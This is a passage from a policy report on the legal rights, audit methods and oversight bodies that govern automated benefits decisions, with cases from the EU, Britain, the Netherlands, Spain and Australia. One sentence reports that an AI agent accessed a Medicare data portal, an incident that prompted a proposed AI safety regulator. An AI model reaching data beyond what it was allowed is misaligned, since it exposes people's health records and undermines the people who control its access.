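These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act a few weeks before that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems in areas such as access to essential services, which include benefits.

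If a public authority is already using a high-risk system on that date and does not significantly change its design, the authority and the provider have longer to comply, until August 2030. An agency that launches a risk score in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

The Act's bans already affect welfare agencies. They have applied since February 2025 and cover social scoring (European Commission, 2025). An authority may not score people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if this leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from facts with no apparent connection to fraud, such as the nationality of a person's spouse.

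### The right not to face a computer alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, whether or not the software counts as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as stopping a benefit does.

The right under EU law has three exceptions: the person has given explicit consent, the automated decision is necessary for a contract, or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards for the person's rights. Benefits agencies rely on the last exception. German social law, for example, allows a fully automated benefits decision when nothing in the case requires an official to handle it.

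The word "solely" leaves the loophole Green described, in which an official gives token approval to an automated decision. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) raise the same objection in *The Inscrutable Code?*, their study of automated government in Britain.

#### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed that gap in December 2023. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, but it gave her only general information, arguing that the weights it used were a trade secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, since the bank had refused the loan.

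The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it (Gregor, Wong and colleagues, 2025, *Automated Decision Making*). Without this ruling, nobody would have had to explain anything, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score and SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing.

The ruling can apply to a benefits decision even if an official signs it. If caseworkers follow a score in 98 of every 100 cases, a court could well find that they draw strongly on it, though the Court of Justice set no threshold. Two weeks after the ruling, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to software that the public employment service used to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work, and sent the case back to establish how much counsellors relied on the estimates.

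In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the software actually applied to their data. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

Data protection authorities can demand files, enter premises, and fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4 per cent of turnover for breaching data protection rights. Each country decides whether its authority can fine public bodies. The Netherlands allows it, so the Dutch regulator could fine the tax authority over its childcare benefits data.

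#### Britain loosens its version

Britain kept the GDPR after Brexit, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with effect from February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by software alone for most purposes if they tell the person, let them comment on and contest the decision, and offer human intervention. The older, stricter approach still applies to special category data, such as health records.

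A decision is "solely" automated under the new law if it has no meaningful human involvement. This appears to require more than a click of approval, but the Act lets ministers make regulations on which cases count as meaningful, so the government that runs the benefits system can influence what counts as a human decision. British courts may take SCHUFA into account, but it has never bound them, because the Court of Justice decided it after Brexit.

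The practical change is smaller for benefits than for banks or employers, because the 1998 law had already authorised computers to decide claims. The DWP could therefore use the exception for decisions authorised by law, though claimants had the right to be notified and a month to ask for a human decision. The Universal Credit advances model falls outside the rule in any case if the official's check is meaningful. Even under SCHUFA, it would be hard to argue that an official draws strongly on a score they never see.

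### SyRI: a court rejects a system it could not see

The Dutch government created the System Risk Indication (SyRI) to find benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Under 2013 legislation, a group of public bodies, such as a city, the tax authority and the benefits agencies, could ask the social affairs minister to run it on a particular area. A central office replaced names with codes and linked records from up to 17 categories, including work, tax, housing, education, debts and benefits. Software compared the linked records with a risk model. Analysts examined the matches, and the people they considered worth investigating went into a register of risk reports for up to two years.

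The state used SyRI only in poorer districts of cities such as Rotterdam, Eindhoven and Haarlem. It did not tell residents that it had analysed their data or that they were the subject of a risk report. The Council of State and the data protection authority had criticised the plan before parliament passed it.

A coalition of civil rights groups sued, joined by the trade union federation FNV. Alston, the UN rapporteur on poverty, sent the court a brief supporting them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and allows the state to interfere with it only where necessary in a democratic society.

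The judges accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim and that the state may use new technology for it. But they held that a government that adopts such technology has a special responsibility to strike a fair balance with privacy, and that the SyRI legislation failed to do so. The state had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people would adapt their behaviour, so the court could not check how the model worked and residents could not defend themselves against a report. Because the state used the software only in problem districts, the judges also saw a risk that it would link fraud to low income or a migrant background, and nobody outside the state could verify that it did not make this link. They found that the legislation set too few limits on the amount of data and required no independent review before a project began.

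The court declared that the legislation behind SyRI had no binding effect. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended. The court left open whether a risk report is an automated decision under Article 22, though it found that a report significantly affects a person's private life.

Secrecy usually helps agencies, because claimants who cannot obtain evidence rarely win, but in The Hague it helped the claimants. The judges expected the state to show that its system was verifiable and did not require residents to prove that it was biased. The ruling did not establish whether the model discriminated. The court's objection was to the legislation, so a law that allowed a narrower range of data and required disclosure to residents and independent checks might have survived.

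### BOSCO: the public may read the code

The Spanish government gives poorer households and some others a discount on their electricity bills, called the *bono social*. Electricity suppliers handle the applications, but government software called BOSCO checks each applicant's eligibility against official records and sends the supplier the result. BOSCO applies fixed rules, so it probably falls outside the AI Act.

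Civio, a non-profit newsroom, built an online tool to help people check whether they qualified for the discount. Civio then found that BOSCO was turning down people who qualified, including some on widows' pensions. In 2018 it asked the government for the program's technical specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the government to release the specification and the test results but not the code, which it treated as intellectual property.

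Civio took the case to court and lost twice. The government argued that publishing the code would violate its copyright and help attackers break into a system that holds sensitive data. The National High Court accepted this argument in 2024.

The Supreme Court reversed the result on 11 September 2025 and recognised Civio's right to the source code. It reasoned that when software decides whether people get a social right, citizens need to be able to understand how it works. They may sometimes need the code itself to check whether the program follows the law it is supposed to apply. Copyright did not automatically override that interest, particularly where the state owned the software. The court took the security risk seriously but thought openness can also improve security, because outsiders find weaknesses that the owner then has to repair.

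Civio's right to see BOSCO's code goes further in one respect than any right in the AI Act. Civio did not have to be a claimant, prove harm or persuade a regulator to act, and the software did not have to be AI. A mistake like the Arkansas diabetes error would be visible to anyone who could read the program. But the case took seven years. The court weighed the interests in one dispute, so another agency can still argue that its fraud model deserves more protection than an eligibility check. Access to the code also does not repay the people BOSCO wrongly refused, who would still have to claim.

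### Australia's new line in the privacy policy

From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must disclose automated decisions in their privacy policies. Gregor and colleagues explain that the duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect someone, or to do something substantially and directly related to making it. It therefore covers tools that only help an official decide.

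The policy must list the kinds of personal information the programs use and the kinds of decisions they make or help to make, but it does not have to explain the rules. Under this duty, the Robodebt agencies would have had to disclose that software used tax records in raising debts, but not that it averaged a year's income. The government has said it supports adding a right to ask for meaningful information about a particular decision in a later round of reform.

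### Who can use each law

Claimants, outsiders and regulators get different things from these laws. The row for the AI Act describes the position from December 2027.

| Law | Right for the affected person | Access for an outsider | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian and British authorising provisions | Ordinary review and appeal | None | None |
| New Zealand's 2026 amendment | Ordinary review and appeal; a person must be available to decide | Two commissions comment on the standard | None |
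| EU AI Act | Notice that the system is in use; an explanation on request | Regulators can see documents, data and sometimes code; the public can read the database | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover; each country decides for public bodies |
| EU data protection law, Article 22 | No solely automated decision, with exceptions; information about the logic | Regulators can demand files and enter premises | Up to €20 million or 4% of turnover; each country decides for public bodies |
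| British data protection law since 2026 | Notice, a chance to contest, human intervention | The Information Commissioner can demand files | Up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover |
| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 8 (SyRI) | Protection of private life | None as such | None, but a court can set the legislation aside |
| Spanish transparency law (BOSCO) | The same right of access as anyone else | Anyone can request the code, subject to a balancing of interests | A court can order disclosure |
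| Australian privacy-policy duty | General information, not reasons for a decision | Anyone can read the policy | The information commissioner's general powers under the Privacy Act |

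## What does an outside audit examine?

Several of these laws let a regulator demand files or code, but few specify what to do with the material. An outside audit of a benefits system has to establish whether people receive what the law entitles them to. Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *System Cards for AI-Based Automated Decision Systems*, set out 56 audit criteria as a benchmark, covering a system's data, model and code and the system as a whole. They wrote the criteria for machine learning, but most benefits software has no trained model. An auditor who began with the model would have found nothing to examine in Robodebt. It makes more sense to begin with the law and finish with the people the system has already harmed.

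### Legal authority, rules and data

The auditor needs to see the legal provision that allows software to make the decision, and all the legal advice the agency received before launch. That includes advice the agency did not follow, because the Robodebt proposal that reached Cabinet left out the lawyers' warning. An agency fails this part of the audit if it lacks a clear provision, as New Zealand's welfare ministry did for 32 of its 33 automated processes, or if it skipped a required procedure, as Arkansas did with its public notice.

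The auditor then compares the statute with the business rules, the written instructions from which programmers build the software. The auditor has to look for both conditions in the law that no rule applies and rules that no provision supports, as was the case with income averaging.

The auditor works out some cases by hand, then enters them into the software to see whether it follows its rules and gives the same results. Robodebt's formula was right for people with steady earnings, so only a test case with uneven earnings would have exposed its fault. A good set of test cases also includes some just above and just below each threshold, and some in which a person's circumstances change partway through a payment period.

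A correct rule still produces a wrong payment if the data is wrong. The auditor traces each item of data to its source, checks which period it covers and compares a sample with original documents such as payslips. People can also drop out of the data. *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), a report by the Dutch government's independent auditor, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), criticises agencies for treating the absence of error messages as proof that processing had worked. Comparing the number of applications received with the number of decisions issued is safer. If 200,000 applications enter a system and it issues 199,400 decisions, 600 people are still waiting and have no refusal to appeal against.

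### Counting the errors

To measure the error rate, the auditor draws a random sample of decisions and has experienced officials decide each case again from the original evidence, without seeing the software's result. Complaints cannot replace this sample, which must include refusals because a check of payments alone would miss anyone the system wrongly turned away. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's aged-care investigation did not measure an error rate this way.

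Suppose a system makes 200,000 decisions a year, and an auditor finds that 28 in a random sample of 400 are wrong. That is 7 per cent. Another sample of 400 would give a slightly different figure, so the auditor reports a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 samples out of 100:

0.07 ± 1.96 × √(0.07 × 0.93 / 400) = 0.07 ± 0.025

The true error rate is probably between about 4.5 and 9.5 per cent, or roughly 9,000 to 19,000 wrong decisions a year. Even the lower figure would justify action. A sample of the same size would be nearly as precise for a system that made two million decisions, because the margin of error depends mainly on sample size. Halving the margin would take 1,600 cases.

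The 28 files are more useful than the percentage because they can show what went wrong. If the errors in 20 of them have the same cause, the agency can search its records for everyone else it affected. The problem is more likely to be in data entry or training if all 28 have different causes.

A sample of 400 claims will often miss rare faults. A fault that affects one claim in a thousand would harm 200 people a year, but the chance that the sample contains no affected claims is 0.999^400, or about 67 per cent. Well-chosen test cases are more likely to find the fault.

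### Comparing groups

Comparing error rates between groups takes more cases. Suppose the true rate is 5 per cent in one group and 10 per cent in another. The auditor accepts a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference that does not exist (which gives the 1.96 below) and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (which gives the 0.84). The number of cases needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

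To tell a rate of 5 per cent from one of 7 per cent, the auditor would need about 2,200 cases in each group. If a minority makes up 5 per cent of claimants, a random sample of 400 will contain only about 20 of its members, so the auditor has to sample that group separately.

If the system uses a risk score, each group's sample also has to include people with low scores. The *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) calls random sampling a valuable way to reduce the risks of profiling.

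An agency clearly fails if its error rates differ between groups with no lawful explanation. It also fails if, like DWP, it lacks the data to say which claimants belong to which group. The auditor should report the missing data as a finding, not as a clean result.

### Staff, letters and appeals

The auditor needs to know how officials check the software in practice, beyond the agency's description of how they should. Logs record how long officials spend on each case and how often they change a result. If the software is wrong in 7 per cent of cases and officials change 0.2 per cent of its results, they correct at most one error in 35. The auditor can also add cases with known mistakes to the queue, count how many the officials catch, and withdraw the cases before anyone acts on them. If officials have no legal power to change the result, as with Australian aged-care assessments, the auditor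 can record a failure without any test.

To check notices, the auditor needs the letters claimants actually received, with evidence of delivery, and tries to redo the calculation from each letter alone. Many of Michigan's online questionnaires would have failed the delivery check.

Appeal statistics should include withdrawn cases and waiting times as well as results. The auditor should also collect rulings against the agency and ask what it changed after each one. In 2017, an auditor of Robodebt would have found that the agency had changed nothing in response to such rulings.

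### Checking explanations against the statute

An auditor can read a few hundred notices, but a large agency may send millions. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, tried to automate part of the work for CalFresh, California's version of the SNAP food programme. Counties must explain each CalFresh decision in a notice, and the researchers' method tests whether that explanation is consistent with the state's eligibility regulations.

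A language model, OpenAI's o1, translates each provision into a logical rule and stores it with its citation. For example, one rule is that a household is ineligible if its gross income exceeds the limit for its size. The model then translates the county's explanation into the same form, and other software adds the facts of the case. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once, then looks for a contradiction. If it finds one, it lists the provisions involved.

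In one case, San Diego County stopped the benefits of a man who lived alone, explaining that his income was over the limit. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefit, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The solver found the explanation consistent with the decision. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the explanation, the solver found a contradiction and identified the income provision.

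The researchers tested the method on 50 decisions from appeal hearings, ten each on income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. They ran each case as it stood and again with the outcome reversed. The solver classified about 98 per cent of the 100 versions correctly, and all its mistakes were in the student cases. It was worse at identifying the right provisions. Its F1 score, which is 1 when perfect and falls with both missed and wrongly listed provisions, ranged from 0.51 for income cases to 0.83 for citizenship cases.

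Reversed outcomes are easy to catch because they contradict the explanation, but a county is unlikely to grant someone food aid on the grounds that he earns too much. Real mistakes are more likely to involve a wrong income figure or household size, and then the explanation and the outcome agree. The researchers accept that the method tests whether the explanation holds up legally, not whether the decision was right. A refusal on a ground that the regulations never mention might also pass, since it need not contradict any of them. To catch it, someone would have to encode the duty to pay every household that meets the conditions.

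The choice of income limit is another weak point. The San Diego hearing decision lists an ordinary limit of $1,354 and a higher limit of $2,082 for households that qualify under wider rules. The researchers used the higher limit. The man's income exceeded both, but for someone with $1,700 a month, the result would depend on which limit the software applied.

The method cannot handle provisions that call for judgement, and no agency has used it in its daily work. It could still help by scanning every letter and picking out those a lawyer should read. Since it examines only the explanation, it works for rules-based software as well as for AI.

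### Repairing past decisions

When an agency has found a fault, the auditor asks whom the fault affected, how the agency searched for them, what it repaid, and whether it reversed penalties and recalled debts from collectors. An agency fails if it corrects the software for new claims but leaves the old decisions standing, or repays only people who appealed. The auditor can test the search by sampling people the agency classed as unaffected.

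To recalculate an old decision, the agency needs the original data and the version of the software it used at the time. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is far too short for this. Robodebt pursued debts from five years earlier, and an agency that goes back that far to collect money should keep the records it would need to refund money over the same period.

### How much the auditor can see

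The auditor's conclusions depend on what the agency hands over.

| Access | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Unequal treatment of groups; sudden changes in refusals or flags | The cause; whether a decision was right, unless the auditor also has the facts |
| Rules and documentation | Missing legal authority; conflicts between rules and statute | Whether the installed software follows the documents |
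| Code and data | Coding mistakes; the facts a model uses; old suspicion in its training labels | What staff do with the results; facts that were wrong before they entered the system |
| Live test cases | What the working system returns for a chosen claimant | How common errors are; faults that nobody thought to test for |

Reporters in Rotterdam had the model, so they could identify which facts raised a score. Reporters in Sweden could not, because they had only outcome data.

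An auditor who read only the documents for Arkansas's care formula could have missed the diabetes error, because the mistake was in the version the vendor had installed. Running a test case for a person with diabetes would have exposed it without access to the code. For rules-based systems, documents and live tests together can find most faults, but the auditor still needs a sample of case files to count them. For a risk score, the auditor also needs the training data and the outcomes of past checks.

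### Nine Dutch systems, then three a year

Of the outside auditors described here, the Netherlands Court of Audit has been auditing government algorithms the longest. Its first study of the subject, *Understanding algorithms* (2021), includes an audit framework that covers governance, model and data, privacy, and IT controls, and considers ethical questions in all four areas. The framework applies to simple rules as well as machine learning.

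In 2022 the court used the framework to examine nine systems, and three met all the basic requirements, as it reported in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022):

| System | Met the requirements | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching welfare recipients' data to check payments | Yes | |
| Medical fitness to drive | Yes | |
| Addressing traffic fines | Yes | |
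| Housing benefit | No | Control over who could reach or change the system |
| State pension applications | No | Control over who could reach or change the system |
| Pandemic support for businesses | No | Control over who could reach or change the system |
| Passport photo quality | No | The agency could not check its vendor's software |
| Searching for earlier registrations of migrants | No | No clear agreements with the outside supplier |
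| Forecasting crime | No | No check for bias |

The auditors asked each agency how it limited every risk in the framework, and used documents and interviews to judge the answers. If a control did not work, they rated the remaining risk high unless the context or another safeguard reduced it. A system failed if a high risk remained on at least one important point. The court had picked systems that affect many people and seemed likely to have problems, so the result of three in nine cannot be used to estimate how common failure is across the government. The court also left out systems no longer in use, such as the childcare benefits model.

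These audits examined controls and did not reassess a sample of claims. The housing benefit system failed because the agency could not show who was able to alter it, which does not mean that tenants received the wrong amount. Welfare data matching passed, but that does not settle how its results are used, because the system sends signals to municipalities, which decide what to do about them. Robodebt went wrong at that step, in how the results of data matching were used.

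The government asked the departments' own information and privacy officers whether the six systems could stay in use while the agencies fixed the problems, and accepted their assurance that the systems could. Some agencies disputed the findings, and the court called the responses of the police and the migration service worrying.

The court has audited algorithms every year since. It examines three a year, according to a junior minister's letter to the lower house of parliament, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Tweede Kamer, 2025). *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (DutchNews, 2024) reports that a survey by the court counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or testing. About half had no proper risk assessment, and 120 were in regular use. At three a year, the court would need 40 years to examine those 120.

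#### The unemployment risk scan

The court's most informative audit on benefits came in May 2025. Since 2022, UWV, the Dutch employee insurance agency, has used a risk scan to find people who caused their own unemployment, for example by resigning, and so may not qualify for benefit. The scan selects 70 per cent of the files sent to investigators, and the other 30 per cent are a random sample. The investigators do not know which are which. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek ministerie van SZW* reports that they found culpable unemployment in 17 per cent of the scan's files and 5.5 per cent of the random ones.

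The scan was about three times as good as chance, roughly what DWP claims for its advances model. But UWV gave percentages, where DWP gave only a ratio, so an outsider can work out that 83 per cent of the people UWV's scan selected had done nothing wrong. UWV put the cost at about €14 million and the potential benefit at €29 million to €44 million a year. It estimated that checking every application would take at least 1,600 staff, compared with about 145 using the scan.

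The court examined 55 risks and found that UWV controlled most of them well. UWV had justified each fact the model used. However, it did not actively tell applicants how it processed their data, which breaches the GDPR. It also controlled software changes so loosely that someone could alter the model unnoticed. UWV tested for indirect discrimination by age and sex but not yet by race or nationality. It had begun a pilot with the national statistics office and a government research institute to learn how to do so. The Algorithm Register's *Risk scan of Negligent Unemployment* still listed the scan as in use in December 2025.

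#### Results in 2026

The systems the court examined for its 2026 reports included iTrechter, which the police use for profiling. In its answers to a parliamentary committee, published in the vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the court said that the police had made no data protection impact assessment for iTrechter and had taken no measures against indirect discrimination. In about half the profiles the auditors examined, the police had not explicitly justified the personal data they used. Four years earlier, the court had also criticised a different police system for lacking a privacy assessment and checks for bias.

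In its broader reporting on benefit payments, the Algemene Rekenkamer told parliament that weak supervision of UWV and the pensions agency left it uncertain whether €4.4 billion of payments to people disabled since their youth were lawful. The court uses "uncertain" to mean that the minister could not show that the payments followed the rules, so some or all of them may have been correct.

Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, who work for the court, write in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government* that agencies greatly improved their privacy records after audits. They are judging their own work, but they also report that one organisation was trying to finish more than fifty privacy assessments with a small team, and that auditors have no standard method for deciding whether an agency has dealt with bias adequately.

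### When a new audit is due

An audit covers one version of a system, run on one set of data under the law at the time. If any of these changes, the system needs a new audit.

Changes in the law are the easiest to anticipate. The income limits in the San Diego case applied only from October 2019 to September 2020, so software that passed an audit in September 2020 could have given wrong answers in October if nobody had entered the new figures. The Dutch framework includes a question about models built on one year's rules and used in the next. An auditor has to test whether a legal change has reached the software.

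Data can change without notice. A new payroll format may shift the date earnings appear, or a recession may bring in claimants unlike those in the training data. Amsterdam's model behaved differently in its pilot than in testing, though possibly by chance. The auditor can decide in advance how large a change, such as a 25% rise in refusals or in flags for one group, will prompt a new sample.

Retraining a model changes its weights and can introduce new errors, even if the agency uses the same facts and the same program. A vendor's update or a different cutoff score also changes who gets a decision or an investigation. If an agency controls changes as loosely as UWV did, an auditor cannot be sure the version in use is the one that passed the audit.

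The agency doesn't need a full audit after every change. It can rerun the stored test cases after each update, at little cost, and call in the auditor if any answer changes without a legal reason. A new random sample each year would catch gradual changes that the test cases miss, such as staff checking less carefully as they come to trust the software.

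## Who should do the overseeing, and with what powers?

An overseer has to draw the random sample, demand the legal advice and return a year later to see whether the agency has repaid people. An agency's own staff could do much of this, but they answer to the managers whose system they are checking. Governments have instead used or proposed several kinds of outside body, some to examine systems that are already running and others to decide whether an agency may start using one.

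### Public bodies that examine running systems

An ombudsman already hears from people a system has harmed, so giving it audit functions is one of the cheapest options. Under the Ombudsman Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025), Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman can obtain documents, question witnesses, enter premises and examine records remotely. It can refer questions to the Administrative Review Tribunal and report an agency that fails to act on its findings, but it cannot order the agency to change anything.

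The government introduced a bill to strengthen these powers after the royal commission found that officials had misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt. iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* reported that the bill made it an offence to withhold reasonable assistance, unless access would put electronic records at unacceptable risk. Mark Dreyfus, then attorney-general, said the duty to assist covers all the Ombudsman's work, including checking whether agencies have followed its recommendations.

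The Ombudsman's complaints team received only $2.3 million over four years and $700,000 a year after that (amounts in this section are in Australian dollars). At $150,000 a year per employee, $700,000 pays for four or five people. If an audit takes 1,200 hours to decide 400 cases again and another 1,200 to examine the law and the software, those people could finish about three audits a year with no other duties. Services Australia alone has more than 600 automated processes, which would take them about 200 years to audit.

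An ombudsman does not have to wait for complaints. The Law Society of NSW's *Use of automated decision making by government* (2025) describes how the New South Wales Ombudsman researched which functions agencies in that state had automated and how they managed the risks.

A national audit office chooses its own subjects, has wide access to government records and reports to parliament. The Netherlands Court of Audit is the main example. An audit office can show that an agency has lost control of its software, but the government may keep the system running, as the Dutch government did with all six that failed the court's audit in 2022.

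A data protection authority can often do more than recommend. The Dutch regulator, for example, fined the tax authority over the childcare benefits data. A fine on a public agency mostly moves public money from one account to another, so an order to stop using the data matters more. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) is writing guidance on the new privacy-policy duty, and its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026) invited comments for that guidance in May. In the EU, the authorities that enforce the AI Act will be able to take high-risk systems out of use, but not systems that only follow fixed rules.

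A government could also create a regulator for the purpose. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of British MPs and peers, called for one in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee found that many British regulators deal with some of the harms of AI but that nobody co-ordinates them. It wants an AI bill that bans the most dangerous uses. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wants a single regulator with "the teeth to ensure enforcement" (UK Parliament, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). The Australian government has also proposed an AI safety regulator, after an AI agent accessed a Medicare data portal (iTnews, *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*).

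A new regulator can hire the specialists it needs and start with powers designed for the job. But Parliament would have to define its remit by how a system affects people, not by whether the software counts as AI, so that it also covers a spreadsheet that sets a disabled person's budget.

### Checks before a system goes live

New South Wales requires its agencies to assess their own AI projects and to send the largest or riskiest to a review committee that includes experts from outside government. Such a panel can raise a problem before anyone loses a payment, while the design is still easy to change. But it relies on what the agency submits, cannot stop a launch if its role is only advisory, and doesn't see the version the vendor installs after the review.

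The federal government announced an AI Review Committee at the end of June 2026. *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that the committee's members are experts from across government. It can therefore be independent of a particular agency but not of the government.

Registration can also serve as a checkpoint. Will Bateman's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2021) proposes a model law that would require public bodies to address auditing and risk management before they enter a system on a public register. Most existing registers require only a description, which an agency may write long after it starts using the system.

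Some American cities let elected politicians decide whether departments can acquire surveillance technology. In San Francisco, departments have needed approval from the Board of Supervisors since 2019. A similar rule for welfare would require a council or parliament to vote on each high-risk system.

Ben Green, whose study of human oversight found little evidence that officials catch software's mistakes, proposes a two-stage process he calls institutional oversight. The agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its planned human checks will work. The public or its representatives then review that justification, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only if they approve.

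Green's scheme moves the burden of proof from critics to the agency. When Australia's health department stopped assessors from overriding the aged-care tool, critics had to collect examples of wrong results. Under his scheme, the department would have had to show beforehand that a formula was suitable for the decision. An agency that promised human review would also have to test whether its reviewers noticed planted errors, which would have prevented them from approving results with a click.

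The value of public approval depends on the evidence that voters and politicians receive. Cabinet approved Robodebt on a proposal that never mentioned averaging. The Dutch parliament, however, knew of the objections to SyRI and passed the legislation anyway. Politicians who want the savings may judge the risk poorly, particularly when most of their voters will never claim the benefit.

### What private auditors would need

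Private firms could supply staff that public bodies lack. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked at how 13 mostly American audit schemes work, in areas from company accounts to children's toys and nursing homes, and applied the lessons to AI.

In six of these schemes, the company under audit chooses and pays a private auditor, who must be accredited. In four others, a regulator inspects the company directly. In the remaining three, the company or its customers do the checking. All 13 give the auditor some access to confidential information, but only four require anyone to publish the results.

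#### Who chooses and pays

The strongest evidence is about how auditors are paid. In a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool instead of by the factories they inspected. The trial also assigned auditors at random and had others recheck their work, so payment may not explain the whole improvement. Car owners tend to choose lenient testers. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before.

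Raji and colleagues prefer that a regulator or accreditation body select auditors, or that a central fund pay them. They also suggest an oversight board modelled on the one the United States created for company auditors after the collapse of Enron, an energy firm whose auditor also sold it consulting services. The board could set standards, discipline auditors, require them to rotate and stop them selling other services to the organisations they audit.

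By this standard, several of the reviews described earlier were weak. Amsterdam hired Deloitte to examine Smart Check, and Canadian departments choose their own peer reviewers. These reviewers may have done honest work, but agencies that choose their own reviewers can avoid strict ones.

#### Access, training and protection

An auditor with no right to see the system can examine only what its owner offers. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, commissioned an audit of its own product. The auditor reviewed the documents for just one of the company's assessments and did not independently test its data or models. Raji and colleagues consider access the biggest weakness of AI auditing. They argue that trade secrets need not prevent access, since an American standards agency tests companies' face recognition models through an interface without taking the models away.

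Outsiders who investigate without permission take a legal risk. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to researchers at New York University who were studying its advertising, and a German group said Instagram had threatened it. Raji and colleagues want professional standards to define when an auditor is liable, so that auditors who follow them have some protection. An auditor who sold confidential data or ignored security rules could lose accreditation. Benefits auditors would also need a right to handle claimants' records, which privacy law might otherwise stop an agency from sharing.

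Accreditation should depend on training and shared standards, because qualified inspectors often disagree. In one study, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions differed on how to apply the health code 60 per cent of the time. Training and peer review made them more consistent. Officials who re-decide benefit cases for an audit would need the same preparation, or their disagreements would inflate the error rate.

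Raji and colleagues would allow law firms, journalists and public interest groups to be accredited as well as academics, partly because academics tend to study questions that are new to their field. They favour accreditation by a professional body over a state licence, because licensing restricts the supply of auditors and the evidence that it raises quality is mixed.

#### What happens after the audit

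Their proposal would put every audit report on a register, with at least a summary available to the public or to people whose requests the register's managers approve. Regulators could use the reports to enforce the law, and auditors would repeat their checks periodically. They cite repeated audits of Facebook, which showed that its advertising system still discriminated after the company had said it was dealing with the problem.

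They also cite the American accounting board's practice of keeping some faults secret if the audit firm corrects them within 12 months. This would be a bad rule for benefits. A company can repair an internal control quietly, but a claimant who is losing money every fortnight needs to know about the fault while there is still time to appeal and find the payslips.

Raji and colleagues leave open how the law should make an organisation act on a bad report. Most of their evidence is about private companies, which can lose customers or investors when an audit goes badly. A welfare agency keeps its claimants however badly it performs, so publication puts less pressure on it and a legal duty to respond matters more. They also concede that their evidence is selective, and that features studied one at a time may work only in combination. An independent auditor with no access, for example, would achieve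 little.

### Australia's unfinished reform

In July 2023, the Robodebt royal commission made two recommendations about automated decisions, which the Attorney-General's Department paper *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) quotes in full. In Recommendation 17.1, the commission said the government should consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations on agencies' websites, and business rules and algorithms open to independent expert scrutiny.

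In Recommendation 17.2, the commission asked the government to consider creating or expanding a body that can "monitor and audit" automated decisions. The body would examine the technical side of each process and whether the process is fair, free of bias and usable by the people it serves. The commission did not recommend that this body be able to order changes, so a government could implement 17.2 in full and still let agencies ignore the results.

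Both recommendations were that the government "should consider" reform, and it agreed to do so. The department held a consultation from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. In its consultation paper, it counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automation, some with safeguards and others with none. The paper focused on transparency and safeguards and deferred work on recommendation 17.2, which would be "informed" by the new framework.

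#### What the consultation heard

The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises 41 submissions, eight roundtables, three smaller meetings and a survey with 20 respondents. Eighteen of the 20 thought it very important that people could ask for a review, and 17 that a human could correct an error. Ten wanted stricter rules for software than for officials, eight wanted the same rules for both, and nobody wanted looser ones. Eleven thought agencies should be able to adapt the rules to their needs, and seven wanted the same rules for every agency.

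Twenty volunteers cannot represent the public. The submissions and meetings are more useful. The department lists monitoring, error correction and auditing among their main themes, but it did not name a body to do this work.

#### What the Ombudsman asked for

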